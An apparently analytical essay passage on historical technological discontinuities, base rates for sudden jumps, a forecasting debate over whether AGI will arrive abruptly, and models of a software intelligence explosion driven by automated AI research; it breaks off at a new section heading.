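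The 32 per cent also depends on what one counts as a separate trend. The pyramid accounts for three of the twelve, since AI Impacts separately tracked the tallest structure ever, the tallest freestanding structure ever and the tallest freestanding structure at the time, and the pyramid was all three. The Great Eastern accounts for two more. Counting areas instead of trends would raise the share to nine out of 21, or 43 per cent, though three of those nine involve crossing the Atlantic. Grace considers the number of events more interesting than the number of jumps, because one can always define more trends that are nearly the same. She had corrected so many errors that she was sure others remained, but she would have been surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three entries.

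Some of the jumps may also come from fitting the wrong curve. All ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others contained a jump of at least ten years, compared with about half of the 20 trends with a consistent shape. If ship sizes were following the hyperbola that fits the Royal Navy's biggest warships, the Great Eastern was 11 to 13 years early rather than 400.

### How some of the jumps happened

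Nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive power partly because of the large gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Chemical explosives draw on the electromagnetic force, while nuclear ones draw on the much stronger force that holds atomic nuclei together. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, estimates that materials typically hold about a hundred thousand times more nuclear energy than chemical energy per unit of weight. The least energetic nuclear fuel on her list holds more than a thousand times as much energy as the most energetic chemical one, and no fuel on the list falls between them.

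A powerful new source of energy can start with only a small improvement. The first jet cars to beat piston-engined cars were only slightly faster, and jet cars then kept improving. Nuclear weapons could not start that way because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, and there is no nuclear explosion below that mass. Grace concluded that if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and spent a little on weapons every year, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then powerful ones. A commenter objected that small nuclear explosions are possible. The United States later built a weapon equivalent to only 10 tons of TNT, and a bomb made from impure plutonium would fizzle. Another commenter replied that even the small weapon looked much more like other nuclear weapons in energy per weight, the measure that jumped.

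Physicists began to think a nuclear bomb was plausible only in about 1939, and within a few years America was spending heavily on one. But the bomb did not make explosions cheaper. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, an early bomb cost about $16,800 to make per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. Dividing the cost of the whole Manhattan Project among the nine bombs America had built by 1946 raises the bomb's figure to $111,000 a ton. These comparisons are rough, and the TNT price covers only the explosive in a conventional bomb. The jump in energy per weight is much more secure, since other reasonable ways of fitting the earlier trend still put it at more than 3,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

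The first non-stop Atlantic flight was a jump because aircraft needed a range of about 1,600 miles before they could compete for the crossing record, however fast they flew. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the record-holding liner of 1909. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, four times as fast as the best liner.

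Grace thinks forecasters could have predicted that the intercontinental missile would make a similar jump, because it coasts for most of its flight and so has to be launched very fast to go far. By her estimate, even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, while the fastest aircraft on AI Impacts' list before the missile flew at 288 knots. Once rockets were improving faster than aircraft, the first rocket able to cross the ocean was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin.

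The Paris Gun was a jump in a direction that hardly anyone had been pursuing. The German army used it in 1918 to frighten Parisians by shelling the city from about 75 miles away, and its shells rose 42 kilometres. It was a poor weapon, with a small payload and a barrel that needed frequent replacement, and it was only accurate enough to hit a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

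Altitude records are patchy, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) warns that it could easily have missed other military projectiles. The previous record it knew of was set by a German naval gun in 1914. But even if altitude had risen evenly between that gun and the one that beat it four years later, each year would have brought more than fifty years of surprising progress. Every altitude record between the balloons of the 1800s and the space rockets of the 1950s seems to have come from the German military, which suggests there was little competition. The record for the height reached by people was less erratic. The only jumps AI Impacts lists for it are Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight in 1961, which was 23 years ahead of trend, and the Apollo 8 flight towards the Moon in 1968, which was five years ahead.

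The 1987 superconductor came from a new kind of material. For 75 years, researchers had slowly raised the temperature at which a material could carry electricity without resistance, mostly by trying different metals and alloys. By the 1980s the record was 23 degrees above absolute zero, and the leading theory appeared to rule out anything much above 30. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller then switched from alloys to ceramics containing oxygen and copper. Their 1986 material worked at 35 degrees, which was only modestly ahead of the trend, and Grace did not count it as a robust discontinuity. A related ceramic reached 93 degrees the next year, a 58-degree gain that would have taken about 141 years at the old rate of 0.41 degrees a year. By 1993 researchers had passed 130 degrees, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*.

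### Famous advances that did not jump

Important inventions often improve outcomes roughly in line with existing trends. Penicillin is widely considered a great medical breakthrough, so AI Impacts looked for its effect on syphilis, one of the main diseases it treated. Neither cases nor deaths in the United States fell ten years ahead of trend, and deaths fell most steeply slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. The previous drug was very unpleasant to take, but effective enough to be nicknamed the "magic bullet". Penicillin's main advantage may have been that patients could tolerate it. AI Impacts looked only briefly for a sudden drop in the broader burden on patients and found no clear one, because treatment had been improving rapidly for decades.

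Chess programs improved even more evenly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracked the rating of the best program from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Progress was so regular that a four-year jump in 2008 stood out.

The 2012 image-recognition program AlexNet is a harder case, because it beat its rivals by a wide margin. It mislabelled 16.4 per cent of the pictures in that year's ImageNet competition, while every other team that year and in the 2010 and 2011 competitions mislabelled at least 25 per cent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* nevertheless puts it less than ten years ahead of trend. That trend covered only two years, so it was hardly a guide to the next decade. The ten-year test is also very hard to pass in a fast-moving field. Suppose the best error rate had been 25 per cent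 in 2011 and was falling by 2 percentage points a year. AlexNet would then have been about three years early. To be ten years early, it would have had to cut the error rate to about 3 per cent.

Chess and image recognition were the only AI trends in the AI Impacts study. They show that AI can improve without a large jump, but two trends are too few to show that it usually does. AI Impacts also found no jumps in the energy of particle accelerators or in how much information telecommunications could carry over a distance.

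### Jumps and changes of slope

Jumps often came at the start of a period of faster progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump of ten years or more. In 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of trend. The record had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year, and afterwards it rose by 129 a year. Maximum light intensity had been growing by half a per cent a year before the argon flash of 1943, a very bright artificial light, and it grew by an average of 90 per cent a year for the next 65 years. Grace inferred that fast progress was much more likely after a jump, though she called this a quick observation that needed checking.

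Part of the link comes from the way AI Impacts measures jumps. If people set a new record every year and the pace suddenly becomes 11 times faster, the first record at the new pace contains 11 years of progress at the old one. That puts it ten years ahead of the old trend, so it counts as a jump even though only the rate of progress changed. If records come every five years, a threefold increase in pace is enough. A sharp enough acceleration will therefore often count as a jump when it begins. Acceleration alone doesn't explain the 1987 superconductor, which was 140 years ahead, because one year at the new rate equaled only about 14 years at the old one.

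A jump does not guarantee faster progress afterward. About forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the Great Eastern by many measures, and no one built anything taller than the great pyramids for millennia. The telegraph and the new superconductors introduced approaches that other people could improve on, whereas the Great Eastern and the pyramids were mostly very large versions of something familiar. A funder deciding whether to spend more after a jump would benefit from asking which kind it was, but AI Impacts did not test whether this distinction predicts what happens next.

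### Whether effort makes progress smoother

If Christiano is right that crowded fields advance more smoothly, jumps should be rarer in the things people try hardest to improve. AI Impacts offers some indirect evidence by sorting its metrics by how close they come to the purpose of the work. It counts the size of a ship as a feature, which is good to have but not the main point, and the amount of cotton a worker can gin in a day as performance, which is closer to what people want. The 16 metrics for product features averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the six metrics for product performance had a jump of a century or more.

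The gap is partly due to which trends AI Impacts chose. More than half the jumps in product features came from two subjects, the size of ships and the height of structures, and many of those were the same event appearing in several trends. A fairer comparison is the share of metrics with any jump, which was 13 out of 16 for product features and 7 out of 22 for the rest. That is still a large difference, but features are also easier to measure. Grace noted that people may be better at spotting jumps in them, and that the three metrics closest to overall value had such poor data that the researchers could have missed a jump.

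Atlantic travel gives a more direct comparison, because competition for the same record rose and fell. From the 1840s, shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial honour for the fastest passenger liner, and the record rose in small steps. Fewer people seem to have cared about the record in the age of flight. In 1979, a 1965 airliner set a record for subsonic crossings, apparently without much planning. Jumps were larger in this later period, which AI Impacts says "weakly supports" the idea that they come in neglected metrics. But aircraft differed from ships in other ways too, and the largest jump came in 1919, when several teams were racing to win a large prize from a newspaper.

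In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace (2015) tests two explanations for smooth progress against the case of the bomb. The first is that every possible project gets a little cheaper each year and people carry out each one as soon as it is worth the money, so nothing new should be a sudden bargain. The bomb was very powerful but also very expensive, which seems to fit, but nobody had been waiting for the price to fall, because physicists hadn't thought a bomb was possible. Grace found more support for the second explanation, that people search hard for improvements in what they care about most, and that there are usually plenty of small ones to find. Armies, for example, care about the weight of a bomb, but they care more about how much destruction they can afford.

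Even that conclusion depends on which costs one includes. A nuclear bomb needs one aircraft, while an equivalent conventional raid needs a fleet and its crews. Christiano estimated in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that, counting the development of the bomb, attacking cities with the first atomic bombs cost about as much as firebombing them, and that by 1950 it was ten times cheaper. If he is right, the full cost of destruction fell quickly, but over a few years rather than all at once. He also thought that the gap in physics made the case for a jump much stronger here than for any other technology, so the bomb was not a strong test of his view.

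Grace listed the effect of effort among the questions that the study had not answered. AI Impacts recorded progress per year, not per unit of effort. Two jumps of the same size may therefore call for opposite funding decisions. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel decided to build on that scale, and it lost money for years. Relative to the money and iron that went into it, it may not have been a jump. By contrast, the new superconductors came from two researchers who changed the kind of material they were testing, so a little work in a new direction brought a very large gain.

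Nine of the robust jumps of ten years or more have happened since 1900, seven of them by 1960. If jumps were lucky finds that became more frequent in proportion to effort, as in world B, most should have come later, because research spending grew so much over the century. The dates are therefore slight evidence against the idea that more research produces more jumps. The evidence is weak because it rests on nine events from a hand-picked set of trends, and because most of the research done since 1960 had nothing to do with the size of ships or the height of towers.

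### What the Manhattan Project's money bought

The Manhattan Project is the clearest example of why progress per year should be distinguished from progress per unit of effort. The Brookings Institution put its cost at about $20 billion in 2014 dollars. If America had instead spent $200 million a year, and progress had depended only on total spending, the bomb would have taken a century. AI Impacts subtracts waiting time from its measure, so it would have recorded a jump of about 6,900 years instead of 7,000. The surge of spending in the 1940s therefore explains why the bomb came when it did, but almost none of the size of the jump.

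If explosive power were plotted against spending instead of time, it would still jump, staying flat through the first billions of dollars and then rising sharply. About 90 per cent of the money went on building factories and producing the material for the bombs, and a commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thought the bomb would have arrived even more abruptly without this industrial bottleneck. The jump may not have required $20 billion. Around half the cost went on enriching uranium by several methods at once, and other countries later built bombs for much less. Grace took this to suggest that America had paid a great deal extra for speed because it was at war.

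The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month, and replacing it took eight years, mostly for lack of backers. The businessman Cyrus Field kept raising money and forming new companies until a second cable succeeded. Grace thinks his persistence may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years without much affecting how large a jump either cable made.

Grace suggests that the size of the Manhattan Project's result may partly explain the size of its budget, as well as the reverse. People who need toothpaste will buy a bucket of it if the shop doesn't sell tubes. Similarly, a government that could have built a slightly better bomb for a small sum might have started with that, but only a very powerful bomb was possible, so the choice was between spending a fortune and getting nothing.

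## What past technologies can and cannot tell us about AI

People nominated AI Impacts' cases for their apparent jumps in progress, so a forecaster who wants a starting estimate for AI needs a sample that wasn't selected for jumps. *Added techprior database* (Nuño Sempere, 2020) provides one, drawn from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology.

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

Sempere, a forecaster, looked at 50 technologies, from aviation to condoms and portable gas stoves. He mostly read the Wikipedia article on each and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. He thought that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the definite or possible jumps (24 per cent of all 50 technologies) as big: aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and PCR, a method of copying DNA.

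Wikipedia's editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities when they wrote the list. Sempere could also count technologies with poor numerical records, which AI Impacts had to drop. But the ratings are Sempere's own impressions, and he suspected that his interest in jumps had made him see too many.

A member of AI Impacts later compared the two studies. AI Impacts had investigated seven of the 12 technologies that Sempere rated big and found a large, robust jump in three. If the same share holds for all 12, about five of the 50 technologies (10 per cent) had a jump that would meet AI Impacts' standard. Sempere had guessed four (8 per cent), though he thought the standard too strict because it excluded the fall in book prices after the printing press.

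### Disputed entries

Rohin Shah went through Sempere's 12 big jumps, warning that he knew little about most of the fields. Transistors were the least convincing example. Sempere meant the MOSFET, a 1959 design that made modern chips possible, but Shah noted that the first ones were slower and less reliable than existing transistors. Another commenter argued that people care about how much computing they get for their money, and that the MOSFET had hardly changed that trend.

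In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimated the cost of a standard calculation on devices from the 19th century to 2006. Converted from his logarithmic rates, the cost fell by about 36 per cent a year from 1945 to 1955, 35 per cent a year from 1955 to 1965, and 30 per cent a year from 1965 to 1975. The arrival of the MOSFET is not noticeable in this price trend.

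But computing did not always progress smoothly. Before the mid-1940s, its cost fell by only 0.6 per cent a year. Nordhaus dates the start of a much faster decline to about 1944, when engineers were replacing mechanical calculators with relays and vacuum tubes, though he warns that his estimates before 1945 could contain large errors. Sempere's sample misses this change because it includes transistors but not computers.

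Shah objected to other entries for different reasons. Radar improved very quickly during the Second World War, but governments were spending heavily on it, and gradualists expect more effort to bring more progress. The amount of petroleum people burned rose suddenly, as happens whenever a better product replaces a worse one, but Shah would rather know whether it suddenly became easier to heat a home. Ford sped up car production enormously, but hardly anyone had worked on the problem before.

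He accepted printing, nuclear weapons and spaceflight as jumps, and leaned towards accepting rockets and aluminium. Those five would again make up 10 per cent of the sample. Sempere may also have missed some jumps. He gave cryptography only a medium rating, for an unbreakable cipher called the one-time pad, but a commenter thought the real jump was Diffie and Hellman's key exchange. Because so much depends on judgment, any share from about 8 to 24 per cent seems defensible.

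### From a century to five years

Catastrophists predict that AI will jump at around the time it reaches human level, which is much more specific than a jump at some point in its history. Shah thought 24 per cent was reasonable for the whole history of a field, but said that it could easily go with 5 per cent or less for a particular stretch. If a jump is equally likely at any time, then:

*chance of a jump in a given period ≈ chance over the whole history × length of the period ÷ length of the history*

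A 24 per cent chance over a century is about a 1.2 per cent chance in any given five years (24 × 5 ÷ 100), and a 10 per cent chance over a century is 0.5 per cent. Many of the histories in the sample are also much longer than a century. Spreading the 24 per cent over the roughly 250 years since the Industrial Revolution began again gives about 0.5 per cent for any five years.

Leaving out printing, Sempere found that technologies with a big jump took 88 years on average to reach it, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. This suggested a yearly chance of about 1 per cent for a technology that jumps at all. For AI, he raised the chance of ever making a large, robust jump to 30 per cent, and the yearly chance, if it does make one, to 2 per cent. Together these imply about a 3 per cent chance of such a jump within five years. He said that he had not made this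 adjustment "in a principled way", and that the figures might hold only while people are doing the research.

The size of the predicted jump matters too. Most of Sempere's big jumps changed one industry, whereas a catastrophist may expect AI to go from modest usefulness to world domination. Shah thought this was a reason to give the catastrophist's jump an even lower probability. He gave a higher probability to milder events, such as the world economy doubling in one year before it has doubled over a four-year period. Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff refers to such an event, so it doesn't conflict with a low base rate for technological jumps.

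### What would justify a higher estimate

The calculation assumes random timing, but the arrival of AGI is not a random date. Some technologies jumped when they first became able to compete with what they replaced, as aircraft did on the Atlantic crossing. If half of all big jumps happen within five years of that point, the chance of a jump around AGI would be 12 per cent, ten times the earlier figure. Sempere's database records whether a jump came at the beginning of a technology, which for AI was the 1950s. Forecasters instead need a record of what happened when each technology caught up with its predecessor.

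AI Impacts named several other findings that would change its mind, including a pattern of valuable technologies causing jumps when they first appear. It had seen no such pattern, but had not specifically looked for one. Historians of technology could look for one, and could also check whether very simple inventions tend to cause jumps, but they can't establish how simple intelligence is.

Evidence from AI itself would count for more. AI Impacts would raise its estimate if a recent AI system turned out to have jumped on a measure that people were already working to improve. That would raise the base rate and suggest that people who expect a jump are noticing something real, even if they can't explain it well. Evidence that people differ very little in some important mental skill would also support the catastrophist's case, because AI could then quickly go from worse than nearly everyone to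 better than nearly everyone.

Raising the probability of a jump from 1.2 per cent to 5 per cent takes evidence about four times as likely if a jump is coming as if it isn't. Raising it to 50 per cent takes evidence about 80 times as likely. A suggestive comparison with apes might justify 5 per cent, but hardly 50. Someone who thinks a jump is probable therefore has to believe either that past technologies are a poor guide to AI or that the evidence for an exception is very strong.

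### Forecasting a city-destroying bomb in 1800

Rob Bensinger argued in September 2021 that past technologies are a poor guide to AI. He imagined an alien visiting in 1800 and predicting that entirely new physics would let people build bombs able to destroy at least a city. He then asked how likely it was that the first such bomb would also set fire to the atmosphere or otherwise destroy the Earth.

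Someone who relied on the history of technology would give a very low figure, because no invention had ever done anything comparable. Bensinger thought this was clearly a mistake. The bomb's power depends on physics, and the growth of ships and buildings provides almost no information about that. He knew the real bomb had not destroyed the Earth, but thought nobody in 1800 could have been confident that it wouldn't.

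Shah defended starting from history. If one technology in 20 had made a sudden, huge difference to something people care about, he would start with a 5 per cent chance that the atomic bomb would do so, then adjust that estimate if he learned something specific about the bomb. "Entirely new physics" is a good reason to go higher, though even then he would not completely discard the historical record. For AI, he also started at about 5 per cent, but he knew of no comparable reason to change his estimate.

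He explained the method using the example of a woman called Alice, who has a home in the United States. If that is all we know about her, the chance that she keeps a fake skeleton hidden there is surely below 10 per cent, even though the answer depends only on Alice and not on her neighbours. Learning that she loves Halloween would raise the chance a little, and learning that she runs a haunted house every year would raise it a lot.

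Bensinger argued that once we know we are building something like a new human mind, the rate at which telescopes and steam engines took over the world no longer matters. He compared this to a customer in a bookshop who worries that the shop may not have a certain book. The customer already knows the shop sells books, so it is irrelevant that most shops don't.

The same rule applies in both examples, but we know very little about Alice and something decisive about the bookshop. Bensinger is right that the physics determines what the bomb does, but a forecaster in 1800 did not know the physics, and one commenter pointed out that everything then known was compatible with a bomb that ignites the atmosphere. Without the physics, Bensinger's method gives a wide range of possibilities, while Shah's gives a particular number, though he chose the one in 20 in this example for the sake of argument.

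### Whether general intelligence is a new kind of thing

By the end, Shah thought nearly everything depended on whether AGI involves something comparable to new physics. He saw no reason to think the human brain is a different kind of thing from today's neural networks. He thought human-level AI might be a point on a smooth curve, like the point when ordinary bombs first became big enough to demolish a football stadium, where nobody would expect anything special to happen. As Shah understood him, Yudkowsky believed general intelligence differs in kind from what neural networks do.

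Bensinger preferred not to discuss AGI in terms of new physics, because human brains are already an example of general intelligence. People evolved to survive in small groups, yet the same brains can also do biochemistry and particle physics. By AGI he meant AI that can similarly extend its abilities to fields it was never prepared for. He compared using the brain as an example to telling someone in 1800 that a nuclear bomb would work like the Sun.

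Shah replied that it would depend on whether people in 1800 knew that the Sun wasn't an ordinary fire. Later in the century, people had good evidence that it wasn't. Physicists calculated how long the Sun could have shone if it were powered by collapsing under its own gravity, and geologists found that the Earth was older than that. The Sun therefore had an energy source that nobody understood, and a careful forecaster could have taken the idea of a Sun-like bomb very seriously decades before anyone knew how to make one.

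A commenter on the discussion noted that catastrophists have no such proof about the brain. They would need to show that people can do something current methods could not do with any feasible amount of computing power. Byrnes tries to show this by arguing that language models can't keep building new ideas on new ideas, but his argument is much less secure than a calculation of the Sun's age.

Even proof that a technology works in a new way would not guarantee a jump in performance. The first jet cars and the first of the new superconductors worked in new ways but were only modestly better than what came before. A crude first version can also bring a jump. The Hiroshima bomb split less than 2 per cent of its uranium, which was poor by later standards, but it still destroyed a city.

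Nate Soares restated the disagreement in terms more relevant to a funder, asking whether researchers already have basically all the insights they need for AGI or are still missing large ones.

### Three uses of history

Richard Ngo sympathised with Bensinger but thought he undervalued historical examples, which can be informative in three ways.

Different fields may resemble each other more than we realise. The laws of statistics, for example, apply to many subjects that otherwise have little in common. Ngo conceded that Bensinger's reply, that facts about intelligence have little to do with facts about steam engines, was fairly compelling.

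History also provides evidence about how people make discoveries. If great leaps of insight are rare, and there is a way to reach AGI without one, then researchers will probably get there that way. Bensinger replied that we can't infer from this how powerful the result would be. Even if there were an easy way and a hard way to build a nuclear bomb, we would still need physics to work out how big each explosion would be.

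His reply is correct but answers only half of Ngo's point. How a field reaches a result affects whether extra effort would bring that result sooner, whatever the result is. The history of discovery can therefore help forecast returns to effort, even though it doesn't settle how powerful the first AGI will be.

Ngo's last use for past technologies was to correct forecasters' biases. If people habitually exaggerate the difference between old and new technologies, they are probably exaggerating it for AGI too. Bensinger was not sure this bias exists, and thought a forecaster in 1800 would do better to study physics than to weigh possible biases against each other. He allowed that his comparison with 1800 would fail if we could already observe that current AI systems are essentially scaled-down human minds.

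### Karnofsky's objection

Holden Karnofsky worried that Bensinger's method would lead people to believe too many claims. Many startups promise to revolutionise an industry, and their plans often sound plausible and depend on facts about the physical world that an outsider can't easily check. If Karnofsky gave a sudden jump in AI more than a 5 per cent chance on those grounds, he didn't see how he could avoid giving all of those startups the same chance.

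If a forecaster gives each of 60 such startups a 5 per cent chance of success, about three should succeed. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that none succeeds is only about 5 per cent, so if all 60 fail, the forecaster has good reason to distrust the method. The record Karnofsky had in mind, Thiel's investments in physical technology, is too small and informal for such a test, but somebody could assemble a better one.

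Bensinger could answer that general intelligence has already taken over the world once, when humans evolved, and that no startup's product has a comparable precedent. This is a strong reason to think that AGI will be powerful, and Karnofsky said that he had no similar objection to the claim that AI might take over. But it is a weaker reason to expect sudden progress. People could tell from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but not how good the first aeroplane would be.

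### What history can test

Past data are most useful for testing general rules. Researchers can forecast from the data available at some earlier date, then measure how far off they were. One such test covered the costs of 53 technologies, and its errors gave a realistic range for new forecasts. Researchers could similarly test a claim that progress rarely jumps in crowded fields, provided they decided beforehand what counts as a field and as crowded.

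History can't easily test a theory in which AGI is the only exception to smooth progress. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky would be wrong every year about solar panels, batteries and microscopes if his argument applied to technology in general. Yudkowsky answered that AGIs are mostly like AGIs, and not much like the aircraft industry. Both men therefore expect smooth progress in batteries, so another century of it would not help decide between them.

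The usual measure of a jump, the number of years it is ahead of the trend, also works badly for AI. A commenter on Sempere's estimate imagined that the United States had secretly spent $1 trillion on a single AI project, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. The computing power used in the largest projects was then growing so fast that this 10,000-fold increase would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, too little for AI Impacts to count it as even a moderate discontinuity.

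Gradual progress may also seem sudden to people who aren't following it. Another commenter asked whether the Aztecs would have considered progress in large ships continuous. European shipbuilders had improved their vessels over centuries, but to the Aztecs the ships appeared all at once. A historian who finds a gradual trend has shown that somebody could have seen the change coming, but not that governments or the public would have had time to respond.

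## When AI supplies the research effort

Progress can seem sudden even to people who follow it closely if each advance adds to the effort behind the next. This can happen in AI, unlike in batteries, because better AI can do more AI research. The same smooth relationship between effort and progress that makes progress slow down when the number of human researchers is fixed can then make it keep accelerating.

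Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion if it happens without extra hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software because a developer can put a better AI to work on research almost at once, whereas getting better hardware usually means waiting years for factories.

### How progress can speed up while returns fall

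Most models of such an explosion start from the research equation that Tadepalli and others use for human researchers. Dividing it by the level of technology, *A*, gives the growth rate:

*growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β*

As before, *R* is research effort, *λ* accounts for duplicated work, *β* for ideas getting harder to find, and *δ* is a constant.

Now suppose that AI does the research, so that effort rises in proportion to *A^η*. Putting this into the equation gives:

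*growth rate of A = constant × A^(λη − β)*

Growth therefore speeds up as technology improves if *λη/β* is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

For example, let *β* be 1 and suppose nobody duplicates work, so *λ* is also 1. Each doubling of *A* then takes twice as much research as the last. If *λη* is 1.2, each doubling also makes the AI workforce 2.3 times as large, so the next doubling, with twice the work and 2.3 times the workers, takes 87 per cent as long as the last. If *λη* is 0.8, the workforce becomes only 1.74 times as large, so each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last. The table shows how this difference accumulates for a technology whose first doubling takes a year.

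| *λη/β* | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 years | 81 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 5.8 years | 1.4 years |

At 1.2, all later doublings, however many there are, would fit into another six months. An endless series would take about 7.7 years, or 7.7 times as long as the one-year first doubling.

Returns to effort fall equally fast in all three rows, because every doubling needs twice the research of the one before. The rows differ only in how quickly AI adds to the effort. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore can't by itself rule out an explosion. For computer chips, the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply that *λ/β* is about 5. Progress would have exploded if each doubling of chip density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, but better chips did not produce more researchers.

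A continuous law of this kind can easily look like a jump. Suppose the public sees one new model a year. At 1.2, the first model is twice as good as what came before it, and the seventh is 76 times as good as the sixth. By AI Impacts' formula, the seventh model is only about two and a half years ahead of the previous average pace, far short of a moderate discontinuity. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that larger gains between releases would remove society's chance to learn from the harmful effects of intermediate systems.

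### What physical limits do to an explosion

*A* can't become infinite after 7.7 years, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes it will. The equation may still describe part of an explosion well, just as an exponential curve describes population growth until food runs short. Improvement might stop at the best possible algorithms for existing chips, at the limits of the training data, or well before either. Chan and colleagues note that *λη/β* must eventually fall below 1, but that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

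A limit on speed may apply before any limit on ability. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. If they needed two years to double computing speed, they would then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. Computers would become infinitely fast after four years. Ord shows that this can happen only if the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen by any date, and *A* stays finite however much each round adds.

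Chan and colleagues report that training runs for leading models can currently take three months or more. Suppose each round brings one doubling and can never take less than three months. In the example with *λη* at 1.2, progress would stop accelerating after the tenth doubling, nearly six years in. AI would then be improving 16-fold a year, compared with twofold at the start, so a limit of this kind keeps the rate of progress from becoming infinite but still allows it to be fast. Ord finds a similar path plausible, in which growth speeds up from a human pace to a steady machine pace and later levels off.

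This also makes an explosion hard to recognise from its early stages. If monthly growth were 10 per cent, then 20, then 30, and the pattern continued, growth would get ever faster without reaching infinity at any date, even though the early figures might seem to point to infinity at a definite date.

### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's January 2023 model already included a loop in which AI improved AI. It ranked AIs by the computing power used to train them, adjusted for better software. Davidson estimated that moving from AI doing 20 per cent of human jobs to AI doing all of them would take between ten and a billion times as much of this adjusted computing power, with the most weight around 10,000 times. In the model, AI could speed up its own progress over this gap by attracting investors and by helping to improve chips and software.

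He also explained why the last part could go so quickly. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer able to train the first AGI could run about 100 million copies. Even if the next doubling of software quality took 4 million researcher-years, a hundred times what it took when he wrote, the copies could finish it in a month or less. This assumes the copies could all work at once without waiting for experiments.

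In Davidson's middle scenario, AI could do all human jobs by about 2043. He guessed that investors would recognise AI's importance only around 2034, which now looks far too late. Chan and colleagues report that by 2026 AI companies were investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Davidson's guesses affected the dates more than the explosion itself, but the explosion disappeared if extra researchers mostly got in one another's way or if work that AI could not do delayed everything else.

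Later models focus on those two weaknesses. By 2025 Davidson was working with Daniel Eth on whether software could improve fast enough with a fixed stock of hardware. The papers from 2026 are attempts to estimate this from records of past progress, so they no longer depend on a guess about how much computing power an AGI would take.

### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Chan and colleagues consider what happens once AI does all AI research. They assume that doubling software quality doubles the effective number of AI researchers, so *η* is 1 and the condition for an explosion becomes *λ/β* > 1. They set *λ* at 1.40 and *β* at 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months.

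A *λ* of 1.40 is odd because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Tadepalli and Ord both make the usual assumption that *λ* is at most 1. If *λ* were 1 and its ratio to *β* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, which is still fast. The larger uncertainty is in the ratio itself, as the estimates Tadepalli collected show.

| Area of AI | Central estimate of the ratio | Range |
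|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision (earlier estimate) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Efficiency of running AI (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and it could be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly during the period the data cover, and some software ideas, including the transformer, help mainly at large scale. Chan and colleagues therefore expect a lower ratio if computing power stops growing. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training. Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by counting research paper authors, which leaves out anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped.

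Tadepalli instead counted staff at AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The paper's estimate of efficiency progress is only slightly higher, at about 2.5-fold a year, so the ratio is just above 1. This estimate pools one measure of how efficiently a model can answer science questions with three measures of how efficiently developers can train one. The first measure is the most relevant, because running models more efficiently allows for more AI researchers, and on its own it would give a ratio of about 1.36. But it is based on only a few models over a short period.

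A ratio just above 1 might never produce anything that looks like a jump. If the ratio were 1.07 and *β* were 1, each doubling would take 95 per cent as long as the last. Progress would become ten times faster only after about 47 doublings, when AI would have improved more than 100-trillion-fold. AI could easily reach physical limits before then.

A surge in the research workforce could bring rapid progress sooner, even if the ratio is below 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. Models have used about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work, so an AI that matched an expert and needed no more computing power than today's models could do the work of 20 million researchers, whereas leading companies employ thousands. Even if researchers duplicated so much work that *λ* was 0.5, a thousandfold increase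 in their number would make progress 32 times faster at first. How abruptly that increase would arrive depends on whether AI learns to do research all at once or one task at a time.

### Work that only people can do

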